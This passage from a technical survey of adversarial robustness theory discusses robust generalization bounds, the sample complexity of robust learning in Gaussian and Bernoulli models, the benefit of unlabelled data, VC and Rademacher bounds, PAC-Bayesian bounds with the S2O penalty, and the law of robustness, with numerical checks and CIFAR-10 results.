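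For smoothness 1, κ = 1/2 and $\delta = 0.01$, with constants omitted, the numbers are:

| Clean excess allowed | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.100 |
| 0.003 | 0.069 |
| 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Requiring near-optimal clean accuracy triples the damage the attack does. The direction of this tradeoff is consistent with the lower clean accuracy of defended networks on CIFAR-10, though the theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect for images.

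The conflict can also be very mild. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, over a wide range of radii, no method reaches both the best clean rate and the best robust rate, and that the ratio of the constrained to the unconstrained robust excess grows without limit. But in their example, with $d = 1$, smoothness 1, κ = 1/2 and a radius of $n^{-1/2}$, the ratio is of order $n^{1/24}$. The factor $n^{1/24}$ reaches 2 only at about 17 million examples, and both errors go to zero.

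A result by Morris and Murray also suggests that the trade-off fades for weak attacks. They study the best robust classifier under unlimited data as the attack radius goes to zero. Under regularity conditions, including an essentially unique Bayes classifier, its decision regions converge to those of the Bayes classifier in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either set to the other set. Earlier results showed only that the volume of the region where the two classifiers disagree goes to zero, which would still allow them to disagree in small regions far from the true boundary.

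The experiments fit the theory but are small. In a one-dimensional simulation with 3,000 examples, Zhang, Peng and Yang found that robust excess stayed flat for small budgets, fell over an intermediate range and then levelled off, as predicted. In another simulation, with 400 examples, they chose the box width first by clean validation error and then by robust validation error. The boundary term rose sharply with the radius when they used clean error. Using robust error kept the term much lower and increased clean excess modestly.

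The only real data used to test ALPHA were 569 breast tumour cases with three measurements each. ALPHA's test error, averaged over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.35%, compared with 6.79% for a network trained with PGD and 7.01% for one trained with TRADES. This shows that ALPHA is practical in three dimensions, where neural networks have little advantage.

### Labels that stay away from a coin toss

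Liu and colleagues analyse networks fitted by adversarial training, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and their result looks more favourable. With a target function of smoothness $\alpha \ge 1$ and a suitable network size, they bound the difference between the network's robust error and the lowest achievable robust error by a quantity of order

$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)} + \delta,$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The attack term is $\delta$ itself, which is 0.01 in the running example instead of 0.032.

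Liu and colleagues measure error relative to the best robust classifier, so their bound leaves out the error that the attack makes unavoidable, which Zhang, Peng and Yang include. Liu and colleagues also require $|\eta(x) - \frac12| > c$ for some fixed $c > 0$ at every input, so the two labels are never almost equally likely. If $\eta$ is continuous, it can cross $\frac12$ only in a gap in the data, so this condition again separates the classes, though it allows some label noise. It excludes exactly the inputs that produce the fractional power. When labels may be ambiguous, Liu and colleagues bound only the clean error of the adversarially trained network.

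For a fixed radius, their bound does not shrink to zero as data accumulates, so it does not show that adversarial training eventually finds the best robust classifier. Their bound on clean risk contains a similar $\delta$, which they take as theoretical evidence that robustness can hurt accuracy. But this is also only an upper bound, and they acknowledge that a complete analysis needs lower bounds.

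Neither rate is very informative for images, because their dimension is so high. With $d = 3{,}072$, smoothness 1 and κ = 1/2, the term in $n$ found by Zhang, Peng and Yang is $n^{-1.5/3074}$. This term is 0.995 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and reducing it to one half would take about $2^{2049}$ images. The rate found by Liu and colleagues is even slower. Networks reach 13% clean error on CIFAR-10 with those 50,000 images, so the image distribution must have much more structure than smoothness alone.

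## How many examples robust accuracy needs

If we assume only that label probabilities change smoothly across images, even clean classification seems to need an impractical number of examples. Under stronger assumptions about the data's structure, one example can be enough for clean classification, while robust classification still takes many. In that case, the size of the training set causes the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

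### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class. To draw an example, toss a fair coin for the label $y = \pm 1$ and set

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is Gaussian noise with independent coordinates of variance 1. The vector $\theta$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ controls how much the clouds overlap.

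Someone who knew $\theta$ could label an input by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. The score $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is $d$ on average, and noise moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker with $\ell_\infty$ radius δ can lower the score by δ times the sum of the absolute values of $\theta$'s coordinates, which is at most $\delta d$. So for a fixed δ below 1, the robust error of this classifier goes to zero as $d$ grows, as long as $\sigma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$. The learner, however, doesn't know $\theta$ and has to estimate it from examples.

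The natural estimate is the average $\hat w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the averaging classifier predicts the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$. With one example, $\hat w$ is $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The score on a new example still averages $d$, with fluctuations of order $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the products of signal and noise and $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ from the product of the two noise terms. The predicted sign is therefore usually correct if $\sigma^2$ is well below $\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small enough constant $c$, one example gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.

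An attacker exploits the noise in $\hat w$ as well as the signal. When $\sigma$ is large, the absolute values of the coordinates of $\hat w$ add up to about $0.8\,\sigma d$, so the attacker can lower the score by about $0.8\,\delta\sigma d$. This exceeds $d$ once $\delta\sigma$ is above 1.25. With $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, a radius $\delta$ of order $d^{-1/4}$ is enough, which shrinks to zero as $d$ grows.

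Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each coordinate to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the classifier becomes robust once $n$ exceeds a constant multiple of $\delta^2\sigma^2$, or of $\delta^2\sqrt d$ at this noise level. The theorem assumes $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$ and a radius between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$. Under these assumptions, $64\,\delta^2\sqrt d$ examples bring the robust error down to 1% with high probability.

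A numerical case shows what happens on the training examples. Take $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 5$, $\delta = 0.25$ and a $\theta$ whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. The averaging classifier then has approximately these values:

| | 1 training example | 10 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a training example | 79,900 | 10,800 |
| Average score on a new example | 3,070 | 3,070 |
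| Standard deviation of the score on a new example | 1,440 | 530 |
| Amount the attacker can subtract | 3,130 | 1,160 |
| Clean test error | 1.6% | near 0 |
| Robust training error | 0 | 0 |
| Robust test error | 51% | 0.01% |

This linear rule reproduces the whole pattern with one training example. The estimate $\hat w$ contains that example's noise, which adds $\sigma^2 d$ to the example's own score but, on average, nothing to the score of a new example.

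### Why no learner can avoid the cost

A cleverer method than averaging might still manage with one example. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound for every learning algorithm, linear or not. The proof treats $\theta$ as random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and lets the attacker erase whatever the training set has revealed about it:

1. Given the $n$ training examples, Bayes' rule makes $\theta$ Gaussian with mean $\mu = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\hat w$.
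2. From the learner's point of view, a new example of class $+1$ therefore comes from a Gaussian centred at $\mu$. One of class $-1$ comes from a Gaussian centred at $-\mu$ with the same spread.
3. The attacker subtracts $\mu$ from every example of class $+1$ and adds it to every example of class $-1$. The rules permit this if no coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than δ.
4. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

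The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier. One shift per class defeats all of them.

How many examples the learner needs depends on when $\mu$ becomes too large to erase. Each coordinate of $\mu$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $d$ Gaussian coordinates exceeds the typical one by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. This gives the condition

$$n \le \frac{\delta^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

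under which the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1 - \frac1d)$. Always giving the same answer has a robust error of one half, so a learner with this few examples can do almost no better than ignoring the input.

The number of examples needed thus grows with the square of the radius and with the noise variance. At a fixed radius, with $\sigma^2$ of order $\sqrt d$, it lies between the orders of $\sqrt d/\log d$ and $\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10 images, with $d = 3{,}072$, these expressions equal about 7 and 55, but the constant factors are unknown. The constant in the proof is too loose to help, because with $\sigma^2 = \sqrt d$ the condition at this dimension requires less than one example for any radius below 1. The theorem describes how the number grows with dimension, but it can't give a sample size for CIFAR-10.

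Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The images may have a much lower noise level, or an algorithm may work for the particular $\theta$ of real data even if it fails for most others. The bound averages over all directions of $\theta$, whereas an architecture designed for images has some information built in about which directions are plausible.

Where the bound applies, any learner that fits its training set robustly must have a large robust generalization gap. Because the bound holds for every learner, it does not identify effects specific to adversarial training. It also does not explain why robust test error rises late in training, since the number of examples does not change during training.

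### A distribution where one example is enough

With a small change to the data, robust accuracy no longer needs extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, uses inputs whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$, like black or white pixels. Each class has an ideal pattern, $\theta$ for one and $-\theta$ for the other. Each coordinate agrees with its class's pattern with probability $\frac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

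With $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$ and an attack radius of similar size, linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples to be robust. Beyond a radius of $3\tau$, no linear classifier gets its robust error below one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

A learner can avoid this by rounding each coordinate of the attacked input to $+1$ or $-1$ before classifying it. If the attack radius is below 1, no attack can change a coordinate's sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1%. The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker, so clean learning curves alone are not enough to predict how much data robustness will require.

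MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a fixed thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training examples needed for good robust accuracy. With this layer, robustness at radius 0.1 was close to the best then known. The original network could have learned the same thresholding, so the benefit came from not having to learn it. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values, thresholding made no significant difference.

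They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more images than reaching it on clean inputs. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but harder tasks usually need more data for other reasons too.

### Examples without labels

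In the Gaussian model, the extra examples serve only to average out noise, and most of them don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for a version in which clean learning takes $n_0$ examples instead of one. The averaging classifier has a clean error of at most one third with $n_0$ labelled examples, and a robust error of at most 0.1% with

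$$4\,\delta^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\;\times\; n_0.$$

The first factor describes how much robustness increases the number of examples needed, and it is large only if clean learning needs far fewer examples than there are dimensions. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $n_0 = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is 1.75, and multiplying by $\delta^2$ for a radius $\delta$ below one half gives less than 0.44. If clean CIFAR-10 classification takes thousands of images, the Gaussian model therefore predicts no sizeable gap there, and other properties of images or of training must produce the gap that experiments find.

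Carmon and colleagues replace the missing labels by self-training, which has three steps. The learner averages the $n_0$ labelled examples, uses the resulting classifier to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then averages those with their guessed labels. The final average is

$$\Big(\tfrac1m\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta + \tfrac1m\sum_i \tilde y_i\,\sigma g_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples and $\tilde y_i$ is the guess for the true label $y_i$. Wrong guesses shrink the first term without changing its direction. With high probability its coefficient is at least 1/6, which would hold even if 42% of the guesses were wrong. The noise in the second term averages out as $m$ grows, so the final classifier points ever more closely along $\theta$. Carmon and colleagues show that $288\,\delta^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\times n_0$ unlabelled examples give the same 0.1% robust error.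 This is 72 times the labelled requirement, but the factor does not depend on the dimension.

Uncurated unlabelled images may belong to neither class. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of them are relevant and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant images as it would if all were relevant. When half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant images and so four times as many images in total.

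The experiments directly support the claim about labels. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and trained on guessed labels instead. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. On CIFAR-10, training with 500,000 unlabelled images gave 62.5% robust and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES without them. The extra images improved robustness only when the last step used adversarial training. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

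Unlabelled data seems to help less when examples already far outnumber dimensions. *Unlabeled Data Help* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) shows that, in this setting, plain unlabelled inputs improve the best possible rate at which robust error approaches its minimum by at most a constant factor. The improvement exceeds a constant factor if the extra inputs come with further attributes, such as the face that goes with a hairstyle when the task is to guess gender from hairstyle. A learner can practise predicting the face without any gender labels.

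If the hairstyle and the face are independent once the gender is known, the excess robust error falls from order $d_1/n_{\text{lab}}$ to order $d_1/n_{\text{attr}}$, where $d_1$ is the input dimension, $n_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labelled examples and $n_{\text{attr}}$ is the number of all examples with the extra attributes. In a simulation with five input dimensions and 100 labelled examples, adding 20,000 unlabelled examples with attributes reduced the excess from 0.0096 to 0.0021. Another 20,000 plain inputs reduced it only to 0.0019. With 500 extra examples, the method did worse than using the labelled ones alone. The earlier theorem concerns the step from an almost useless robust classifier to a good one in very high dimensions, so Xing and colleagues' results don't contradict it.

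The method paper *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original Gaussian model. It combines the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues with a similar self-training theorem by Alayrac and colleagues, and concludes that about $\sqrt d$ unlabelled points can fill the gap. The paper uses this result to motivate consistency regularization, a training penalty that pushes a network to treat altered versions of an image alike.

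The derivation has two weak points. First, the ratio of sample sizes grows like $\sqrt d/\log d$, but Wang and colleagues state this rate for the gap between clean and robust *error*, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. Second, their method may well work, but this theorem doesn't explain why, because the method replaces the unlabelled data with altered copies of the training images. The theorem requires independent examples, whose noise averages out, whereas a cropped or flipped copy repeats most of the original's noise.

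### Adversarial training on very small samples

A shortage of data can also make adversarial training counterproductive. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked them by masking a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few training images, and a lower one when there were enough.

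The lower bound for the Gaussian model doesn't predict this, because it applies equally to both ways of training. Clarysse and colleagues tie the effect to directed attacks, which remove information about the class, and they observed it on several image datasets using visible attacks of this kind. Their results therefore show that adversarial training can help or hurt robust accuracy when the sample is small, but not that it hurts against the small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of the standard benchmark.

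### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

Statistical learning theory also has results that hold for every distribution. They restrict the set of classifiers instead, through its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A set of classifiers *shatters* $k$ inputs if, for each of the $2^k$ ways of labelling them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension $v$ is the largest number of inputs that the set can shatter.

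For example, suppose each rule labels points on a line $+1$ to the right of some cut-off and $-1$ to the left. A single point can get either label, depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off gives the left of two points $+1$ and the right one $-1$, so $v = 1$.

Without an attacker, a set of classifiers is learnable if its VC dimension $v$ is finite. If some classifier in the set is perfect, then any classifier in the set with zero training error probably has a clean error below $\varepsilon$ after about $v/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This kind of guarantee is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Robust PAC learning requires the same kind of guarantee for robust error.

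Adversarial training tries to pick a classifier with the lowest robust training error in the set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved by counterexample that picking such a classifier can fail even when $v = 1$.

Suppose $3m$ inputs all have the label $+1$ and their δ-balls don't overlap. The set of classifiers has one for each choice of $m$ of these inputs. That classifier outputs $+1$ everywhere except at $m$ isolated points, its flaws, with one inside the ball of each chosen input but not on the input itself. No two classifiers share a flaw.

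This set has a VC dimension of at most 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier that labels both $-1$ and another that labels only the first $-1$. These two would share a flaw, but no two classifiers in the set do.

Now suppose the data are drawn uniformly from $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner isn't told which. The classifier with all its flaws near the other $m$ inputs has zero robust error. A learner with $m$ examples has seen at most $m$ inputs and can choose a classifier without flaws near any of them, so its robust training error is zero. But at least half of the inputs it hasn't seen are among the $2m$. If the $2m$ inputs were chosen at random, on average at least half of the chosen classifier's $m$ flaws would lie near them, so the expected robust error would be at least $\frac14$. Formally, for some choice of the $2m$ inputs, robust error exceeds $\frac18$ with probability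 at least $\frac17$.

Clean error is always zero because no flaw lies on an input, so the pattern is the same as for the one-example Gaussian classifier. Here, though, more data need not help. Montasser and colleagues combine such sets for all values of $m$ into a single set, still with a VC dimension of at most 1, for which every *proper* learner (one that must output a classifier from the set) fails at every sample size. The flaws are artificial, and nothing suggests that image networks have exactly this structure.

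### A majority vote can succeed

The majority vote of any three classifiers in the set is perfectly robust in this counterexample, though the vote itself is outside the set. No two classifiers share a flaw, so at most one of the three is wrong at any given point, and the vote answers $+1$ everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues showed that a more elaborate vote works for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension $v$. A learner is called improper if, like this vote, it may produce a classifier outside the set. Their bound on the number of examples was roughly $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, defined by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. Since $v^*$ can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, the bound can be exponential in $v$.

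In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential. Bagging is a standard method from the 1990s that trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. In Montasser's version each resample comes from an initial stretch of the training set, drawn with replacement, and each classifier minimizes robust error on its own resample. If the set contains a perfectly robust classifier, the robust error of the vote is, with high probability, of order

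$$\frac{v}{n},$$

plus a small term for the chance of failure. This applies to any kind of perturbation. Without a perfectly robust classifier in the set, the excess over the best one is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Voting helps because the attacker must find one perturbed input that fools at least half of the minimizers, instead of exploiting a flaw in a single classifier. To bound how often the attacker succeeds, Montasser fixes in advance a rule that maps each input to one perturbed copy. The problem is then ordinary classification of the perturbed copies, with a VC dimension of at most $v$, so only a small fraction of the minimizers are wrong on a typical copy. This holds for every rule, including the one that picks the copy that fools the most minimizers.

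The method is computationally demanding because it needs on the order of $v^*$ separate minimizations, and for some sets this is unavoidable. Montasser constructs cases in which any learner that makes fewer than $v^*$ calls to a robust-error minimizer has robust error above one fifth with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has.

Even the improved bound is of little numerical use for large networks, because networks that can fit every labelling of their training images have $v \ge n$, so $v/n$ is at least 1. The theorem also applies to a vote over many minimizers, whereas adversarial training produces one network. Many networks can fit the same perturbed training set yet have very different errors on new images, and neither the number of examples nor the VC dimension determines which one training finds.

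## Bounds from the capacity and smoothness of the network

A bound that distinguishes between networks with the same robust training error must use a measured property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how steeply its output changes with its input. Most robust bounds of this kind start from a known bound for clean error and work out how much the attack increases it.

### Rademacher complexity

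Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Take the training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign $\xi_i = \pm 1$. The complexity of a set $G$ of functions is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(G) = \mathbb E_\xi\Big[\max_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\, g(z_i)\Big].$$

A set with a single function has Rademacher complexity zero, because the function's values do not depend on the signs. A set of $\pm1$-valued functions that can produce every pattern of signs on the examples has complexity 1. The VC dimension depends only on which labellings are possible, whereas Rademacher complexity also depends on the size of the outputs, so a large network with small weights can have low complexity.

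If the functions take values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set, every $g$ in $G$ satisfies

$$\text{average on new data} \;\le\; \text{average on training data} + 2\,\mathfrak R(G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R(G)$ is the average of $\hat{\mathfrak R}(G)$ over training sets. To bound robust error, one lets each function in $G$ be the worst loss of one classifier within the δ-ball around an input. It remains to find out how much taking the worst case raises the complexity.

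### The extra term for linear classifiers

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett derived capacity-based bounds for linear classifiers in 2019. As in the Gaussian model, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the score $y\,\theta\cdot x$ by up to $\delta\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The amount is the same for every example, so the quantity to maximize in the definition of complexity becomes

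$$\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \;-\; \delta\,\bar\xi\,\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the average of the random signs. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Maximizing the first part gives the clean complexity. The second part is positive only if $\bar\xi$ is negative, which happens at most half the time, and the average of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. Therefore

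$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \hat{\mathfrak R}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_\theta\|\theta\|_1 .$$

Suppose the class allows all weights with $\|\theta\|_s \le W$. Then $\|\theta\|_1$ is largest when all weights have the same size, where it equals $W d^{\,1-1/s}$. Apart from the factor of one half, this gives the extra term of the 2019 theorem as Chu (2026) restates it in *Concave Certificates*. The term is proportional to the radius. It doesn't depend on the dimension $d$ if the limit is on $\|\theta\|_1$, but it grows like $\sqrt d$ if the limit is on Euclidean length and like $d$ if the limit is on the largest weight.

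The robust complexity is at least 0.7 times the extra term, however small the clean complexity is, so a tighter proof could not remove the term. This holds because the class contains $-\theta$ whenever it contains $\theta$, and the two have the same $\ell_1$ norm and opposite clean scores. For one of the two, the first part of the expression is at least zero, so the maximum is at least the second part.

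The dependence on dimension comes from a mismatch between the norm of the attack and the norm that limits the weights. For an $\ell_r$ attack and an $\ell_s$ limit on the weights, Chu quotes a 2020 result by Awasthi and colleagues in which the dimension factor is the larger of $d^{\,1-1/r-1/s}$ and 1. The dependence disappears if both norms are Euclidean, or if the attack is $\ell_\infty$ and the limit is on $\|\theta\|_1$.

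For images, the extra term is small even when it grows with dimension. At the usual radius of 8/255, with $d = 3{,}072$ and a Euclidean limit $W$, the term is $0.87\,W/\sqrt n$. An image with every pixel at one half has a Euclidean length of 27.7. If all images had that length, the standard limit on the clean complexity would be $27.7\,W/\sqrt n$, and the attack would add about 3% to that limit.

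Robust fitting can increase the bound much more if it requires larger weights. To convert scores to errors, one chooses a score margin $\gamma$ and counts a training example as an error unless its score stays above $\gamma$ under attack. The complexity term in the bound is then $2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\text{rob}}/\gamma$. Since the attacker subtracts $\delta\|\theta\|_1$ from every score, keeping the attacked scores above $\gamma$ may require larger weights than keeping the clean scores above it. The bound then increases with $W/\gamma$, which depends on the training data.

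### Deeper networks

In a network with several layers, the damage an attacker can do varies from input to input, so the linear calculation no longer works. Chu instead writes the worst-case loss as the clean loss plus the increase that the attack causes. The complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities, and the complexity of the increases is at most their largest possible average. So robust and clean complexity differ by at most

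$$\max_\theta \frac1n\sum_i \big(\text{largest increase in loss within } \delta \text{ of } x_i\big).$$

For a plain multilayer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, this is at most δ times the largest product of the layers' norms, which limits how much the network can stretch distances. Earlier bounds, by Awasthi and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues in 2022, also contained factors that grew with the width, the depth and the spread of the data. Chu's bound doesn't have these factors, but the product of norms can still grow quickly with depth.

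Chu's bound loses the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so at a fixed attack radius the bound on the added complexity does not shrink with more examples. The bound is better in the linear case because the increase is identical at every input, so the random signs largely cancel.

Chu also replaces the Lipschitz bound, which is a straight line in δ, with a concave curve. The curve is lower than the line for layers whose output levels off, such as sigmoid, softmax and normalization layers, and equal to it for linear layers, ReLU units and the usual cross-entropy loss.

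In classification experiments, Chu found that the difference between robust and clean complexity did not grow sharply with depth, width or data dimension. This is some evidence that the factors in older bounds were too large. But this difference is not the robust generalization gap, and a small difference helps little when the clean complexity is already large. If a set of networks can produce every labelling of the training images, the complexity of its zero–one loss is one half, and the bound exceeds 1 even without an attack.

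### A bound from the norms of the layers

PAC-Bayesian bounds measure the fitted network itself instead of the whole set it came from. They ask how much random noise its weights can tolerate. The robust version in current use comes from Xiao and colleagues (2023), and Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate it for Euclidean attacks on fully connected ReLU networks. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

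$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \hat R^{\,\gamma}_{\text{rob}}(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\delta)^2\,k^2 h\ln(kh)\,\Phi(f) + \ln(kn/\eta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(f) = \prod_{l=1}^k \|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_{l=1}^k \frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

The quantities in it are:

- $\hat R^{\,\gamma}_{\text{rob}}$ is the fraction of training examples for which an attack can bring the score of the correct class to within $\gamma$ of another class's score, or below it. This margin is a difference between output scores, not a distance between inputs.
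- $B$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input, and $B+\delta$ is the largest length after an attack.
- $k$ is the number of layers and $h$ the number of units in each.
- $\|W_l\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $l$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product over layers limits how far the whole network can stretch one.
- $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the layer's squared weights. Divided by the squared spectral norm, it gives a number between 1 and $h$ that indicates how many directions the layer really uses.

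The proof has three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to the weights, with the largest variance for which, at least half the time, no score changes by more than $\gamma/4$ on any input.
2. Apply a general theorem that bounds the network's error by a term of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$. Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of noisy weights lies from one chosen before seeing the data. It equals the squared length of the weight vector divided by twice the noise variance if the reference distribution is a Gaussian of the same variance centred at zero, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a better bound.
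3. Extend the noise tolerance to attacked inputs. If two functions differ by at most $c$ everywhere in a ball, their lowest values over the ball also differ by at most $c$. The attack therefore only lengthens the inputs, from $B$ to $B+\delta$.

In the third step, Xiao and colleagues (2023) removed a factor from an earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues. That bound multiplied the norm product by $(1+C)^2$, where $C$ is a further combination of layer norms, multiplied by δ and divided by a lower limit on the size of the loss gradient. For ten layers with spectral norm 2, this combination is about 2.1 million.

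It also makes the bound depend very little on the attack. For grey images of length 27.7 and a Euclidean radius of 0.5, $B+\delta$ is 2% larger than $B$. At radius zero, the formula reduces to the clean-error bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. So for a given network and margin, the terms that limit the clean and the robust generalization gaps are nearly equal. The real gaps differ much more. The final Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues fitted its training images almost perfectly with and without attacks, but its test error was almost four times as high under attack. The formula can account for this difference only through the margins, which an attack reduces.

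### Are the numbers informative?

For networks of realistic size, the bound is far above 1. Because the constant is hidden in the $O$, nobody can read off an exact value, but a short calculation shows how large the rest of the formula must be. In a network without bias terms, two output scores differ by at most $\sqrt2\,B\prod\|W_l\|_2$. If $\gamma$ is larger than this, every training example counts as an error, so any useful $\gamma$ is smaller. Inserting the largest useful value cancels $B$ and the product of norms, and since each term in the sum over layers is at least 1, what remains is at least

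$$\sqrt{\frac{k^3 h\ln(kh)}{2n}},$$

whatever the weights are. For 18 layers of 512 units and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this equals 16.5. With a hidden constant of 1, it would take more than 13 million images to bring it below 1, even for a network with the best conceivable weights.

Bounds for clean error have the same weakness. Chu calculates that a typical complexity term is about 365 for a network with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers and a width of 12,288) and a billion examples.

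A bound of 16 can't certify any robust accuracy. It may still be useful for comparing networks or choosing what to penalize during training, which is how Jin and colleagues use it.

### S2O: penalizing correlated weights

Jin and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise in different weights is independent. Their bound contains two more quantities for each layer. The first is $-\ln\det R_l$, where $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise. This quantity is zero for independent noise and grows as correlations get stronger. The second measures how strongly the noise in the rows and columns of the weight matrix lines up in a single direction.

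Both quantities are smallest when the noise is uncorrelated, and the formula then has essentially the same form as the bound of Xiao and colleagues. The new theorem therefore gives a reason to reduce correlations, but its bound is no smaller than the old one for the same network and noise variance.

Computing these matrices for a whole network would take too much computation, so the training method, S2O (second-order statistics optimization), uses several approximations. It estimates the noise covariance from the curvature of the loss, splits this into a part from the activations and a part from the outputs, and keeps only the activation part of the last layer. The penalty is the sum of squared entries of the resulting normalized matrix, computed on clean and attacked images. Adding the penalty lengthens an epoch from 309 to 368 seconds.

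Jin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius with different penalty weights. Robust accuracy is under PGD with 20 steps except in the AutoAttack column:

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41% | 47.1% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 points |
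| 0.05 | 83.22% | 48.5% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 points |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 48.3% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 points |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 47.8% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 points |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 46.5% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 points |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 46.7% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 points |

A penalty weight of 0.3 cuts the gap by 4.44 points, almost half. But two thirds of this reduction comes from a poorer fit to the training images, and accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than without the penalty. The network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack has a gap of 8.17 points, the largest of the five penalized networks.

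The method does help at small weights, and the improvement extends to other settings. On SVHN, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 60.91% to 64.83%. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a stronger network on a million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 61.0% to 61.4%. In one combination with two other methods, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.9%.

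These experiments test the penalty more than the theorem. Jin and colleagues confirm that S2O lowers the correlations it was meant to lower, but they don't report the bound's value for any network. The penalty also generally restrains the last layer's activations, so it could work for reasons unrelated to PAC-Bayesian theory.

### The law of robustness

If a network outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on its training examples and its Lipschitz constant $L$ is below $1/\delta$, no attack of radius δ can change the sign of the output on any of them. Bubeck and Sellke asked in 2021 how large a network has to be to fit its data this smoothly. Their answer, which they call a universal law of robustness, is that a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have

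$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

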